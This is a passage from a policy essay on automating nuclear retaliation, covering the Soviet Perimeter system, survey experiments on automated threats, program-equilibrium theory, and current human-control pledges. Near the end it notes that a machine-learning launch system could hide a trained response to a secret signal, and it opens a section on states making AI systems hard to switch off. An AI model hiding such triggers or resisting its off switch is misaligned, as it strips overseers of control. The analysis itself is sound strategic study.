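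Under a policy of launching on warning, the Norwegian rocket would in one respect have been the more dangerous of the two, because Russian procedure accepted radar alone for launches that the satellites could not detect. The evidence against an attack was that there was only one rocket and that relations with Washington were far better than in 1983. If Russia still required explosions before launching, as Podvig thinks likely, the president and his generals could again only have issued the preliminary command, and no account suggests that they did.

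Less famous alarms followed the same pattern. In January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran his combat computer in training mode to show a senior party official how the equipment worked, but didn't warn his superiors. Command posts up to the General Staff received a report of a Chinese missile attack. Officers cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the missiles were supposed to hit. By then, leaders planning to launch on warning would have used much of their time to decide, whereas leaders waiting for an explosion would not yet have had to decide anything.

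### Did the officers in the bunker tie the leaders' hands?

Reiter lists automatic retaliation among the five ways that, according to the usual theory, states bind themselves. The others are brinkmanship, alliance promises, small "tripwire" forces stationed abroad, and leaders who are mad or pretend to be. Because leaders dread the wrong war, above all a nuclear one, he expects a government that wants to look serious to prefer spending money in advance, and to bind itself as loosely as it can if it does so at all.

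Reiter (2025) applies this to Perimeter in his later chapter on automation (*Leaders without Reason and Machines without Souls*). He argues that states are "deeply averse" to letting a computer carry out a threat of war by itself, and that none, including the Soviet Union, has done so. The Soviet evidence mostly supports him. Akhromeyev rejected an automatic trigger, Belyakov failed to revive the idea, and Perimeter most likely went on duty with a crew. In a review, the political scientist Gleditsch welcomed the book as a reminder to check attractive theories against evidence.

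Perimeter does not fit Reiter's alternative very well, though. Spending money can show resolve only if the rival sees it, and the Soviets kept Perimeter secret. They seem to have built it to fix a weakness, not to send Washington a message.

Whether a computer makes the launch decision is also a poor test of whether Perimeter bound the leadership. Schelling's argument was about whether the leader can still back down, and a leader can lose that power to other people as well as to a machine. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, describe Dead Hand as a way of delegating authority to lower-level commanders. They list delegation among the things that can make nuclear threats more credible, because a subordinate may be less deterred than a head of state by the prospect of mutual destruction.

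According to Blair, the General Staff held codes that prevented lower ranks from launching missiles by themselves. In a crisis it would send a "fail deadly" message containing part of those codes to a radio bunker south of Moscow. The small team there could then act without further orders once the required conditions were met, and in his account they only had to carry out some mechanical procedures. Yarynich gave the officers more choice, insisting to Thompson that they "can" launch and stressing that word, but in his version too the leaders no longer made the decision.

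Podvig's 2025 paper strengthens this objection. The earlier reference book he edited described the authority to retaliate as something a leader could add to the preliminary command. In the newer account, the preliminary command itself authorised at least one reserve command post to launch if there were explosions and the post lost contact with both the leaders and the General Staff. If so, leaders could not make their missiles ready to fire without also giving some officers conditional permission to fire them. Issuing the preliminary command probably required the agreement of the country's leader, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. After that, a handful of people in a bunker could perhaps have started the retaliation.

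This arrangement harms only a leader who is alive, cut off and would rather not retaliate. Khromov said that Soviet leaders might have treated a single nuclear explosion as an accident and not responded. If that explosion had also broken their communications, the decision would have belonged to whoever was on duty. According to Thompson, that might have been a senior minister or a 25-year-old just out of the military academy.

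Soviet officers did not always obey orders they received through their equipment. In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent about 30 command centres of the Strategic Rocket Forces an order to go on combat alert. All but one recognised it as a mistake and ignored it. But this happened in peacetime, and the order was not to launch missiles. The crew in the Perimeter bunker would have had strong evidence that a nuclear weapon had just hit their country, and no one to ask about it. When Thompson asked Yarynich what he would do in their place, he answered, "I cannot say if I would push the button."

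Reiter could reply that the leaders gave up as little control as possible. They kept the system off in peacetime, set conditions for its use and could switch it off while they still had contact. His theory allows for such a limited loss of control, but the more such cases it allows, the harder it becomes to say what would count against it. Perimeter's secrecy supports his theory, because the Soviet leaders accepted some loss of control without trying to use it to gain credibility in Washington. Eisenhower had done much the same when he secretly predelegated authority to use nuclear weapons.

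## Does handing the decision to a machine make a threat more believable?

As far as anyone knows, no government has ever threatened another with a nuclear launch that a computer would order. Schwartz and Horowitz therefore studied how a target might react by asking British citizens and Members of Parliament to imagine such a threat. The public found it more believable than an ordinary threat. The MPs did not, but they were somewhat more willing to give in to it.

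The two political scientists took their theory from Schelling, who described a driver in a game of chicken committing himself by throwing away the steering wheel. In their version, a state commits itself by handing the launch decision to a computer. Unlike a leader, a computer will launch regardless of the consequences unless someone has programmed it to consider them.

### The Estonia experiments

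The scenario is set in 2030. The war in Ukraine ended in 2025 with Russia holding large parts of the east, and Vladimir Putin is still in power. Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Putin publicly threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia.

In the ordinary version of the threat, Putin decides whether to launch. In the automated version, Russia's AI systems launch a weapon by themselves if early-warning sensors detect a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed Putin's order. In the automated version, they have also confirmed that the system is on.

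Respondents then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Putin's line, which measures how credible they found the threat. They also rated, on a seven-point scale, how strongly they would support Britain helping to cross it, which measures whether the threat works.

Schwartz and Horowitz ran the experiment on 800 members of the public in September 2023 and about 1,060 more in February 2024. For the second group, they removed a sentence saying that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision, because a real system might well include an override. In October 2024, they put the second wording to 117 MPs through the polling company YouGov. Because there were so few MPs, they showed each one both versions in random order.

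| Effect of automating the threat | 800 members of the public | About 1,060 members of the public | 117 MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | Up 12.3 points | Up | No significant change (38.5% and 39.1%) |
| Support for crossing the line | Down | No significant change | Down about 9 points |
| Perceived chance of an accidental launch | Up over 13 points | Up | No significant change (26.3% and 28.2%) |

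In the first group, 20% strongly opposed crossing the line under the automated threat, compared with 10.9% under the ordinary one. But support for crossing it stayed between 42% and 47%, so much of the increase in strong opposition seems to have come from people who were not in favour anyway.

Making a nuclear threat explicit changed opinion at least as much as automating it did. In the 2025 version of their paper, Schwartz and Horowitz report that 54% of the first group would have crossed the line after a vague warning that did not mention nuclear weapons, and 45% after an explicit nuclear threat of either kind. Among the MPs, making a vague warning explicit changed opinion about twice as much as automating an explicit threat, so a leader trying to frighten Britain could have got most of the effect without building an automated system.

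Schwartz and Horowitz point out that the public's fear of accidents might help the side making the threat, much as rocking the boat does in Schelling's example. But NATO has a reason to hold back only if doing so makes a launch less likely. In the first study, automation raised the perceived chance of a launch by 12.3 points if NATO crossed the line, and by over 13 points if it did not. If respondents used the two scales in the same way, they thought that holding back would reduce the danger no more under the automated threat than under the ordinary one.

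### Backing down from a threat no more likely to come true

A nine-point shift among 117 MPs is a net change of ten or eleven people. Any shift is still odd, because on average the MPs thought the automated threat was no more likely to end in a launch.

Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for the automated threat, because the technology is new and nobody can bargain with a computer. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that it is wise to believe in God in case he exists. A cautious person may avoid a terrible enough outcome even if it is unlikely.

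Being unsure of a probability doesn't by itself make the outcome worse, though. Someone who thinks the chance of a launch is equally likely to be 19% or 59% should expect a launch as often as someone who is certain the chance is 39%. The explanation therefore works only if MPs dislike uncertainty for its own sake, or if they expected an automated launch to be worse than one Putin had ordered. The second possibility seems plausible, because the survey asked about the use of "at least one" weapon. An MP might have given both kinds of launch a 39% chance but feared the automated one more, thinking that Putin would stop after one weapon and a computer might not.

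The researchers also suggest that MPs might have found backing down easier to justify to voters if they could blame an unprecedented machine, in which case the machine worked mainly by giving them an excuse.

The result could also be due to chance. The researchers tested three outcomes among the MPs. If automation had affected none of them, and the tests were independent, at least one would still have looked significant about 14% of the time at the usual 5% threshold. The published paper concludes that the incentive to automate is "somewhat limited" because the MPs did not find the automated threat more credible. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, a later article for a general audience, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) call the effects in all their studies "meaningful but modest".

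Participants' answers in these experiments had no real consequences, and an MP filling in a survey has no colleagues, generals or allies to argue with. The scenario also differs from the Cold War cases because Putin threatens to use nuclear weapons first, to protect a conquest, whereas Perimeter and launch on warning were meant for retaliation against a nuclear attack. Putin's threat is harder to believe to begin with, so automation has more room to make it believable. It might add less to a threat of retaliation that most people already believe.

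The second public study is the closest so far to a replication, but the same researchers ran it with the same survey company. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) studies a related question, how AI models behave when they play the leaders in simulated nuclear crises. It cites the finding that automated threats may be more credible because they reduce human control. The British public's answers support that finding, but the MPs' answers do not.

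### What spies can confirm

Respondents read in the survey that the Russian system existed. A real government would have to judge for itself whether it did, knowing that Russia had a reason to lie. If automated threats get better results, a state can try to get those results by announcing a system it has not built, without risking an accidental launch. A rival who agrees with Reiter that leaders avoid binding themselves would doubt the announcement from the start.

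In their later article, Schwartz and Horowitz accept that a claim of automation would be extremely difficult to verify, since no state is likely to hand over its source code. They still think the claim could be plausible. Recent progress in AI makes it technically believable, and a leader who is losing a war may seem desperate enough to try it. The claim may also be more convincing from an autocrat known to distrust his own officers. Public statements would put the leader's reputation at stake, and spies or intercepted messages might support the claim. A demonstration might also help, although the Pentagon cancelled the one the Air Force proposed in the 1970s.

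Most of this evidence could show that a system exists and that someone has switched it on. To show that a leader has bound himself, it would also have to show that he can't switch the system off. Schwartz and Horowitz never told survey respondents that he couldn't. The closest they came was a sentence about a computer making the final decision, which they removed after the first study.

Ruling out an override seems to have made little difference to the public. The later article reports an effect on credibility of over 13 points in a sample of more than 1,000 people, which must be the second group if the article describes it correctly. The effect in the first group was 12.3 points. Most people reading a short scenario probably did not think about an override, but a foreign ministry with a few weeks to consider the threat certainly would.

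### Secret instructions

Economists have studied a similar problem in ordinary bargaining under the name "strategic delegation". People often have a lawyer, sports agent or someone else negotiate for them. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* traces the strategic use of such agents back to Schelling: if a player gives an agent an instruction that nobody can reverse, the instruction binds the player too.

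Suppose two people have £10 to share. One proposes a split, and the other can accept or refuse it. If she refuses, both get nothing. If he offers her £1, she does better to take it, so her threat to refuse is weak. A threat of nuclear retaliation is weak for the same reason. But she could hire an agent, order him to refuse anything below £6, and make herself impossible to reach. If the proposer knows all this, his best offer is £6.

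The order is useless to her if the proposer can't see it. He will offer whatever he expects the agent to accept, and he knows that she would lose nothing by secretly telling the agent to take any offer. Katz (1991) argued more generally in *Game-Playing Agents* that, under certain standard conditions, contracts the other side can't observe do not work as commitments, and the game has the same equilibrium outcomes as it would if everyone played for themselves. One condition is that everybody knows the employer can write a contract that gets the agent to do what the employer wants.

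Katz allowed for exceptions when his conditions fail, and with human agents they may often fail. A rival may fear an officer in a bunker because he has his own views about revenge, even if the rival can't see his orders. A simple launch program just follows its owner's instructions, so if nobody outside can inspect them, a machine may be a worse commitment device than a person.

Hidden delegation can even leave the delegator worse off. In *Strategic Delegation*, Fershtman and Gneezy (2001) had people play a simple version of the sharing game in a laboratory. When the recipient used an agent and the proposer could not observe the delegation, the recipient got a smaller share, because the agent seemed more willing to accept a low offer. Soviet leaders kept Perimeter secret, so their delegation was similarly unobserved, though they may not have been trying to influence anyone in Washington.

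An announced launch system that might contain a hidden override resembles a contract that is announced publicly but can always be renegotiated in secret. Caillaud, Jullien and Picard (1995) analysed such contracts in *Competing Vertical Structures* and found that the announcement sometimes still works as a commitment. Whether it does depends on how one agent's actions affect what the other agent wants to do, and on how directly each employer gains or loses from the other side's actions. Their model is not about nuclear weapons, but it is a reason not to assume that every such announcement is worthless.

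### A 30% chance of an override

The invented attacker in the first section attacks only if he thinks the chance of retaliation is below about 9%. Suppose he thinks there is a 5% chance that a leader who was free to choose would retaliate. Without a machine, the threat would not deter him. A perfectly reliable machine that nobody could stop would raise the chance of retaliation to 100%.

If the attacker thinks there is a 30% chance that the leader has kept a hidden override, he faces a 70% chance that retaliation is certain and a 30% chance that it is only 5% likely. The overall chance of retaliation is then 71.5%. That is still more than enough to deter him, since he would need to be about 96% sure that there was an override before the threat stopped working. This fits Schwartz and Horowitz's argument that a rival doesn't have to be certain about the machine to be afraid of it.

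It takes less doubt to undermine deterrence in the first section's crisis, where the attacker strikes whenever he puts the chance of retaliation below about 55%. If he thinks there is a 30% chance that an override exists, he still puts the chance of retaliation at 71.5% and holds back. But if he also thinks there is a separate 30% chance that the system is a bluff, the chance that the leader has given up control falls to 49%. The overall chance of retaliation is then about 52%, so he attacks.

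The rival's 30% estimate that a secret override exists probably wouldn't stay fixed. A leader who installs one can stop the machine after a false alarm, and he gets the same deterrence as a leader who doesn't, because the rival can't see the difference. He therefore seems to have little reason to leave it out. A rival who follows this reasoning should raise his estimate towards 100%. At 100%, the chance of retaliation would be back to 5%, and the machine would add no deterrence. This would happen even to a leader who had built a system with no override, because he couldn't prove it.

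The rival might have reasons to be less suspicious. *Unobserved Delegation* (Fershtman and Kalai, 1997) shows that delegating can help even when the other side does not observe it. How much it can help depends partly on how likely the other side is to find out and on whether the players will meet again. A leader might leave out the override if he thought spies would discover it, or if he feared his own generals would use it against his wishes. Schwartz and Horowitz add that a government caught bluffing would find it harder to make such claims in future.

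However, reputation is a weak safeguard against a leader secretly keeping an override. If the threat works, nobody crosses the line and the override stays hidden. If it fails and he uses the override, everyone learns that he was bluffing, but he will probably prefer that to nuclear war.

### Programs that can read each other

A rival who could read the launch program would not need to guess what it would do. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) analyzed games in which players submit computer programs to act for them and each program can read the others. He built on the mathematician John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that another program can read.

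Tennenholtz started with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. With the payoffs in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. A player gets more by defecting whatever the other does, so in an ordinary single round both defect.

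Tennenholtz's program compares its own text with the other player's. It cooperates if they are identical and defects otherwise. When both players submit this program, each gets 3. If one player switches to a different program, the other's program defects and the switcher gets at most 1. Neither can gain by switching alone, so Tennenholtz calls the pair of programs a program equilibrium.

He then proved, more generally, that readable programs can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least as much as he could get if the others did their worst to him. The programs do this by punishing anyone who submits a different program, even if the punishment also hurts the player who inflicts it. A nuclear threat needs the same commitment to punish regardless of the harm to oneself, because retaliating does the victim no good.

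The theorem allows unfair outcomes. In the same prisoner's dilemma, the programs could make one player always cooperate while the other defects half the time, giving the first an average of 1.5 and the second 4. The first player would still accept, because he would get at most 1 by submitting any other program. If states could read each other's launch programs, aggressors might benefit as much as defenders, since Putin's threat over Estonia would also be more believable.

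Comparing texts is also a crude test, because a program that behaved identically but contained one extra blank line would count as different and set off the punishment. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer call equilibria of Tennenholtz's kind "very brittle" and study programs that instead run the opponent's program to find out what it does.

A more serious problem for launch systems is that the rival has to know that the code it reads is the code that will run. In Tennenholtz's model, the players give their programs to a shared computer, which compares them and then runs them. A state's launch software would run on its own machines, so the state could show inspectors the real program and later install an update. To rule this out, the state would have to put the program on hardware that nobody could alter and let the rival keep checking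 it, deep inside the state's nuclear command system.

Even this might not be enough. Tennenholtz mentions that the computer running the programs need not have the authority to carry out the actions they select. That hardly matters in his model, because he assumes that the players' chosen actions take place. In a launch system, though, an engineer could put the override between the computer and the missiles, perhaps as a switch on a cable. The inspectors would then have read an accurate copy of a program that could launch missiles only if someone left the switch closed.

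Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, regard full access to another player's program as a strong assumption. In practice, an outsider may only be able to question a system and see how it responds, or may know little more than which company made it. They give each program a *belief* about the other instead of a copy of it. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, players could sustain more cooperation the more their programs revealed. When the programs revealed nothing, the game was the same as the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. By this reasoning, partial inspection of a launch system might make a threat somewhat more believable without making it a full commitment.

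AI could make inspection harder. An engineer can read a short list of rules like the one for Kahn's doomsday machine, but Schwartz and Horowitz note that it is much harder to see how systems built with machine learning reach decisions. Even a rival with a complete copy of such a system might not be able to tell what it would do in a crisis, or whether its makers had trained it to hold back on receiving a secret signal.

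### Players who automated their launch

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports a war game that put players in charge of nuclear weapons, whereas the British surveys put people in the position of being threatened. The 580 players formed 115 teams, each acting as the cabinet of an invented nuclear state. In one scenario, an equally powerful neighbour stirred up a revolt in a disputed region. In a second, more dangerous scenario, the neighbour invaded and considered using nuclear weapons first.

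The researchers told some teams that the enemy had a cyber weapon that could probably cut them off from their own nuclear forces. Other teams had such a weapon themselves, some had both the weapon and the weakness, and some had neither. The researchers chose a worst case, since a real state is unlikely to have a weakness this severe unless its command system is very centralised and has few backups.

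The vulnerable teams did not rush to fire before they lost control. No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, and only 9% did in the second, all of which had a cyber weapon of their own. But many vulnerable teams delegated launch authority in advance to lower-level commanders, or even automated the launch, so that they could retaliate without relying on the command system.

Like the builders of Perimeter, these teams mainly wanted to make sure that retaliation would still happen. Unlike the Soviets, some also meant to tell the enemy about their arrangements. One planned to "emphasize dead hand orders" to its nuclear forces, apparently so that the enemy would see that striking first was suicidal. Another authorised commanders to retaliate after a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system, and wrote that it would inform the other state. It also planned to separate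 part of its nuclear force from the command system. That would have protected that part from the cyber weapon, but the leaders might have been unable to cancel a launch.

The paper does not report how many teams chose automation. Jacquelyn Schneider, who devised the game, told Andersen for *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*, a 2023 article in *The Atlantic*, that players in many of the games wanted to automate their launch capability completely. They seldom explained how they would do it or whether anyone could build such a system before the crisis ended, and choosing automation on a response form is easier than actually giving up control of a nuclear arsenal.

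According to the paper, a little over half of the players had at least 15 years of professional experience, but 18% were students or at entry level, and only 16% identified themselves as having nuclear expertise. The group was more mixed than Andersen's description of former heads of state, foreign ministers and senior NATO officers, which makes the players' choices sound alarming.

The teams also had no live opponent, so they never learned whether their announcements would have frightened anyone. One team planned to publicly "announce" that every nuclear site, including the submarines, could launch on its own authority if the country suffered a nuclear attack or lost the war. The quotation marks are the team's own, so it may have been planning to bluff.

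## Do nuclear states keep humans in the decision today?

Of the nine states with nuclear weapons, the United States, Britain, France and China have publicly promised to keep humans in control of those weapons. Russia has made no comparable promise. Under North Korean law, the country's forces would strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered their command system.

### What the promises cover

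In June 2022, Britain promised in its strategy for military AI to keep humans in the decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain, the United States and France made a similar promise that July in a joint paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Biden administration made one in October in its Nuclear Posture Review, a public statement of nuclear policy. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on a sentence about human control. A month later, Congress put its own version into Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025.

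The latest agreement is the least firm. After Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

| Promise | Operative words | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, June 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" | Any use of AI below the political decision |
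| America, Britain and France, July 2022 | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions | Which actions are critical |
| America, October 2022 | A human in the loop for actions "critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" | How much the human checks |
| Section 1638, December 2024 | "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Warning and advice before the decision |
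| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Everything before and after the decision |
| Trump and Xi, November 2026, in Bessent's words | AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" | What counts as major |

The American, British, French and Chinese positions require only that a human take part in the decision to use nuclear weapons. A government could let AI analyse the warning, rank the president's options and recommend one, and still keep its promise. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, summarises these positions more strongly than their wording supports, as a refusal to integrate AI into key nuclear decisions.

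Only the two texts that mention "informing" also require a human at the warning stage. Congress left that word out of Section 1638, which is only a statement of policy about what AI "should not" compromise and carries no penalty. A 2023 bill from Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu would have barred federal money for a nuclear launch by an autonomous system, but Congress did not pass it. Any president can replace the 2022 review with a new one.

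Bessent's version covers far more than nuclear weapons, but it may mean little in practice. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him speaking of "SI", short for superintelligence, the Trump administration's preferred name for advanced AI. Voice of America reported that the agreement appeared in no written statement released after the talks. China's account, which Catherine Thorbecke quoted in December, said the two countries would keep AI "always under human control", a phrase that covers AI in general. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) pointed out that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

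A human in the loop may matter most in early warning, but may also be least effective there. Horowitz notes that there are no records of real nuclear attacks for an algorithm to learn from, so developers would have to train it on simulated ones. He also cites experiments in which people monitoring a system with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than people with no aid. Those with the aid missed events it had not flagged, and followed its bad advice even when they had correct information in front of them.

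Faster analysis could also give the president more time. After American radars had confirmed an attack, officers and the president shared about eight minutes. If the officers used five, the president had three left. Software that halved the officers' time would give the president five and a half, unless people had to spend the extra time checking the software.

### The proposal for an American dead hand

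In 2019 two American deterrence specialists, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* that hypersonic missiles and stealthy cruise missiles were shortening the time between detection and impact so much that a president might be unable to respond before the attack destroyed the command system. The United States might therefore need an AI system "with predetermined response decisions, that detects, decides, and directs strategic forces". The president would choose the responses in advance, and the system would carry them out.

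This would have been riskier than Perimeter. The Soviet system waited for nuclear explosions and a loss of communications, whereas a system built to respond before an attack landed would have to act on warning data, the kind that was wrong in 1979 and 1980. Lowther and McGiffin mainly wanted to ensure that the United States could respond in time, but a president with no time to overrule the system could not stop it from launching.

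Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's AI centre, rejected the idea when asked about it that September, saying, "No. We do not." He said nobody was keener than he was to bring AI into the armed forces, but nuclear command was the one area where he paused. Luke O'Brien replied on the website that had published the proposal, in an article subtitled "An American 'Dead Hand' Should Remain a Dead Issue". In 2020, Michael Klare objected in a piece for the Arms Control Association that such systems were too prone to error.

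A stronger objection is that the United States does not need to respond so quickly, because it could still retaliate from its submarines. Lowther and McGiffin have a better case on decapitation, an attack that kills the country's leaders, since submarines are of little use if nobody is left to give the order. Britain prepares for this by having each new prime minister write by hand to the commanders of its missile submarines, telling them what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. Lowther and McGiffin repeated their proposal in 2024, but no administration has publicly adopted it.

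### Perimeter's present status

Russia's nuclear doctrine reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president but does not exclude automation. In December 2011 General Sergei Karakayev, commander of the missile forces, told a newspaper that Perimeter was on combat duty and could pass on a launch order when other links had failed. Viktor Yesin, a retired general and former chief of staff of the missile forces, said in 2018 that the system was working and had improved, but he worried that few missiles might survive for it to launch.

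In September 2026, Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* described a huge expansion of Object 1335, a command bunker inside a mountain in the Urals. The Danish journalists had collected more than two million Russian procurement documents. They found that between 2018 and 2024 the military bought over 600 kilometres of electric cable for the site and enough steel to build three Eiffel Towers.

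Podvig (2026), in *Is the Dead Hand back?*, replied that Russia could not have reactivated the system because it had never switched it off. He uses "Dead Hand" for the whole arrangement that lets reserve command posts order retaliation after a decapitation. Perimeter's rockets are one of its communication links, and Object 1335, a bunker whose construction began in 1982, is one of its command posts. Podvig accepts that Russia recently completed a significant upgrade, which probably expanded what the bunker can do, but he sees no sign that its function has changed. He considers it normal for a nuclear power to have a command system that can survive an attack.

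It matters more whether the upgraded bunker needs its crew. The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its "Dead Hand" nuclear retaliation system* (2026) cites a Russian colonel who wrote that the site went on combat duty in 2023, after years of trials. It also quotes retired Major General Victor Khalin, who worked on the upgrade, on its "technical capability to carry out an automatic retaliatory strike".

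Podvig accepts that an automatic mode is possible, but he thinks the Soviets already had the capability in the 1980s and did not use it. In 2006 he had written that Perimeter "did not and does not have an 'automatic response'". Both statements can be true if the automatic mode belongs to the command posts and not to the rockets. Even so, the capability may be older than Surikov's story of a rejected trigger suggests.

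Podvig doubts that it matters much whether the system is automatic or has an operator. An operator deep in a mountain who turns a key whenever a red light comes on does the same job as a wire. He is more worried about automation earlier in the process, when officers assess the warning and leaders issue the preliminary command. His point is a good one for an operator who follows the checklist without thinking, but Yarynich did not know whether he would have pressed the button, and an automatic mode would remove that last chance for someone to refuse.

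Moscow has become more willing to mention Perimeter than Soviet leaders were. In July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, told Trump in an online post to remember how dangerous the "Dead Hand" could be, while joking that it did not exist. *Russia Has Modernised the Perimeter Nuclear Retaliation System* (Esina, 2026), published in the government's newspaper, relayed the findings of the 2026 investigation and called Perimeter automatic. *Expert Kazakov* (Belkin, 2026), on the state broadcaster's website, repeated a commentator's statement, carried by the news site KP.RU, that the system ran around the clock.

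These remarks may frighten people, but they do not show that Russian leaders have given up the power to stop a launch. None of them includes a claim that the president lacks that power. According to Danwatch, the authorities also tried repeatedly to restrict access to the procurement database. If they wanted a rival to believe in such a commitment, they would have reason to leave the evidence public.

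### When Russia would launch

President Vladimir Putin told a conference in Sochi in October 2018 that Russia would use nuclear weapons only once it was certain that an attack was on its way, which its warning system could establish within seconds. He said an aggressor should know that retaliation was inevitable. He called this response an *otvetno-vstrechnyy udar*, a term that Korobushin and Khromov had understood differently. His emphasis on the warning system fits Korobushin's meaning, a launch before the first warhead lands. Podvig thinks that Russia still relies mainly on riding out an attack, as the Soviet Union did.

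Russia's limited satellite coverage gives it a practical reason to wait. The last of its Soviet-designed warning satellites stopped working in 2014, and it launched only six replacements between 2015 and 2022. Without satellite coverage, Russian leaders would depend on radars, which in Korobushin's account confirmed an attack about 14 minutes before impact. They could either prepare to fire on radar data alone or make sure they can retaliate later. Spending on Object 1335 suggests that Moscow takes the second option seriously.

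### China's move towards launch on warning

China has long promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and for decades it planned to retaliate after an attack. The Pentagon now thinks China wants to be able to launch sooner. Its December 2025 assessment, which Korda (2026) reviews in *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, describes an "early warning counterstrike" capability similar to launch on warning. Chinese satellites can reportedly detect a missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three or four minutes. Large ground-based radars could then confirm the attack.

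If an American missile took 30 minutes to arrive and the alert came after four minutes, 26 would remain. Allowing seven minutes to launch a response, as RAND did for Minuteman, would leave 19 to confirm the attack and decide what to do. A missile from a nearby submarine would leave much less time.

China also has to be able to fire quickly. The Washington Times (2025) reported that China launched several intercontinental missiles in rapid succession in December 2024, which the Pentagon took as a sign that it could fire from many silos at once. The Pentagon believes that China has loaded more than 100 of its new silos. Korda and his colleagues at the Federation of American Scientists have not found enough evidence in satellite images to confirm this, though the Pentagon may have other intelligence. The Pentagon also blames corruption for some faulty equipment, including silo lids that malfunctioned,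 a serious defect in a force that has to launch within minutes.

Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, estimate that China has about 600 warheads, with more in production. A country with a larger force can more easily absorb an attack and still retaliate, so China may be gaining the ability to launch on warning just as it needs it less.

None of this breaks Xi's promise to Biden, because a Chinese leader would still decide whether to launch. But he would have less time to decide, and could face the same kind of false alarms as American and Soviet officers did. An agreement between Beijing and Washington to notify each other of missile launches would prevent some false alarms, but Beijing has so far shown no interest in one.

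### Which states would be tempted

Horowitz argues that a state's confidence in its second-strike capability will largely determine the risks it takes with AI. A government gains little from a faster or more automatic response if it trusts its submarines to survive an attack, but it may accept a less reliable system if it expects to lose its weapons or leaders in the first few minutes. He suggests that North Korea or even Pakistan might be tempted. Autocrats may also favor automation because officers who secretly oppose the regime could disobey an order.

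In the first section's invented example, a state could tolerate a false trigger rate of up to 0.6% a year. A weaker state might put the chance of attack at 3% a year and think automation would halve it. It could then tolerate a rate of up to 1.5% a year, or about one false trigger every 67 years. It would probably also have fewer sensors to catch a mistake.

Horowitz gives reasons to doubt that many states will go this far. Armed forces test their weapons, want them to work, and like to keep control of them. He also cites Reiter's argument that leaders avoid limiting their own options. His main exception is Russia, which has been developing Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear-armed torpedo that could in theory wait near an enemy coast for years.

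North Korea's law of September 2022 fits his prediction well. If an attack endangers the command system, its forces are to strike "automatically", according to a plan "decided in advance". "Automatically" may mean only that commanders already have their orders (predelegation), not that a computer would launch anything. Khrushchev's colleagues used the same word about Berlin in 1959. But Pyongyang published the rule, as Schelling would have advised, and of all current nuclear policies this one looks most like a deliberate attempt to restrict a leader's choices. It has the usual weakness that outsiders cannot tell whether Kim Jong Un could call off the strike. The trigger is also vague, because an enemy might endanger the command system with a conventional raid and not realise that it had set off a nuclear strike.

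### Restraint, secrecy or no need

The simplest explanation for America, Britain and France is that they have not needed to automate. Their submarines can survive a first strike, and they have human ways of passing on authority if leaders die, so they give up little by making their promises. Horowitz expects states that are less sure of their forces to be less willing to sign such promises, so the signatories would mostly be governments that feel safe. China is a partial exception because it made its promise while its forces were still growing, but it is reducing its vulnerability by building more missiles and better sensors.

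There is also some evidence of restraint. Shanahan rejected an automatic system on principle, as Marshal Akhromeyev had in Moscow when Soviet leaders feared a decapitation strike. Akhromeyev's decision is more impressive because his government had a much stronger reason to want such a system.

Secrecy makes Russia the hardest case to judge. Khalin's statements are good evidence that the upgraded bunker can work automatically, but they do not show that anyone has ordered it to, or would in a crisis. Podvig's account of the 1980s suggests that Moscow can have an automatic mode for decades and leave it off. A Russian promise to keep it off would matter more than the American one, but outsiders could not check it.

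## Could the same reasoning lead states to make AI systems hard to switch off?

The promises to keep humans in control are mostly about nuclear weapons, but governments have many other uses for AI, from defending computer networks to planning battles. The off switch of such a system is any technical or legal means its owner has to stop it. A state might remove the switch on purpose to make a rival believe a threat or give up trying to stop the system. It might also lose the use of the switch for reasons unrelated to rivals.

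### Losing the switch by accident

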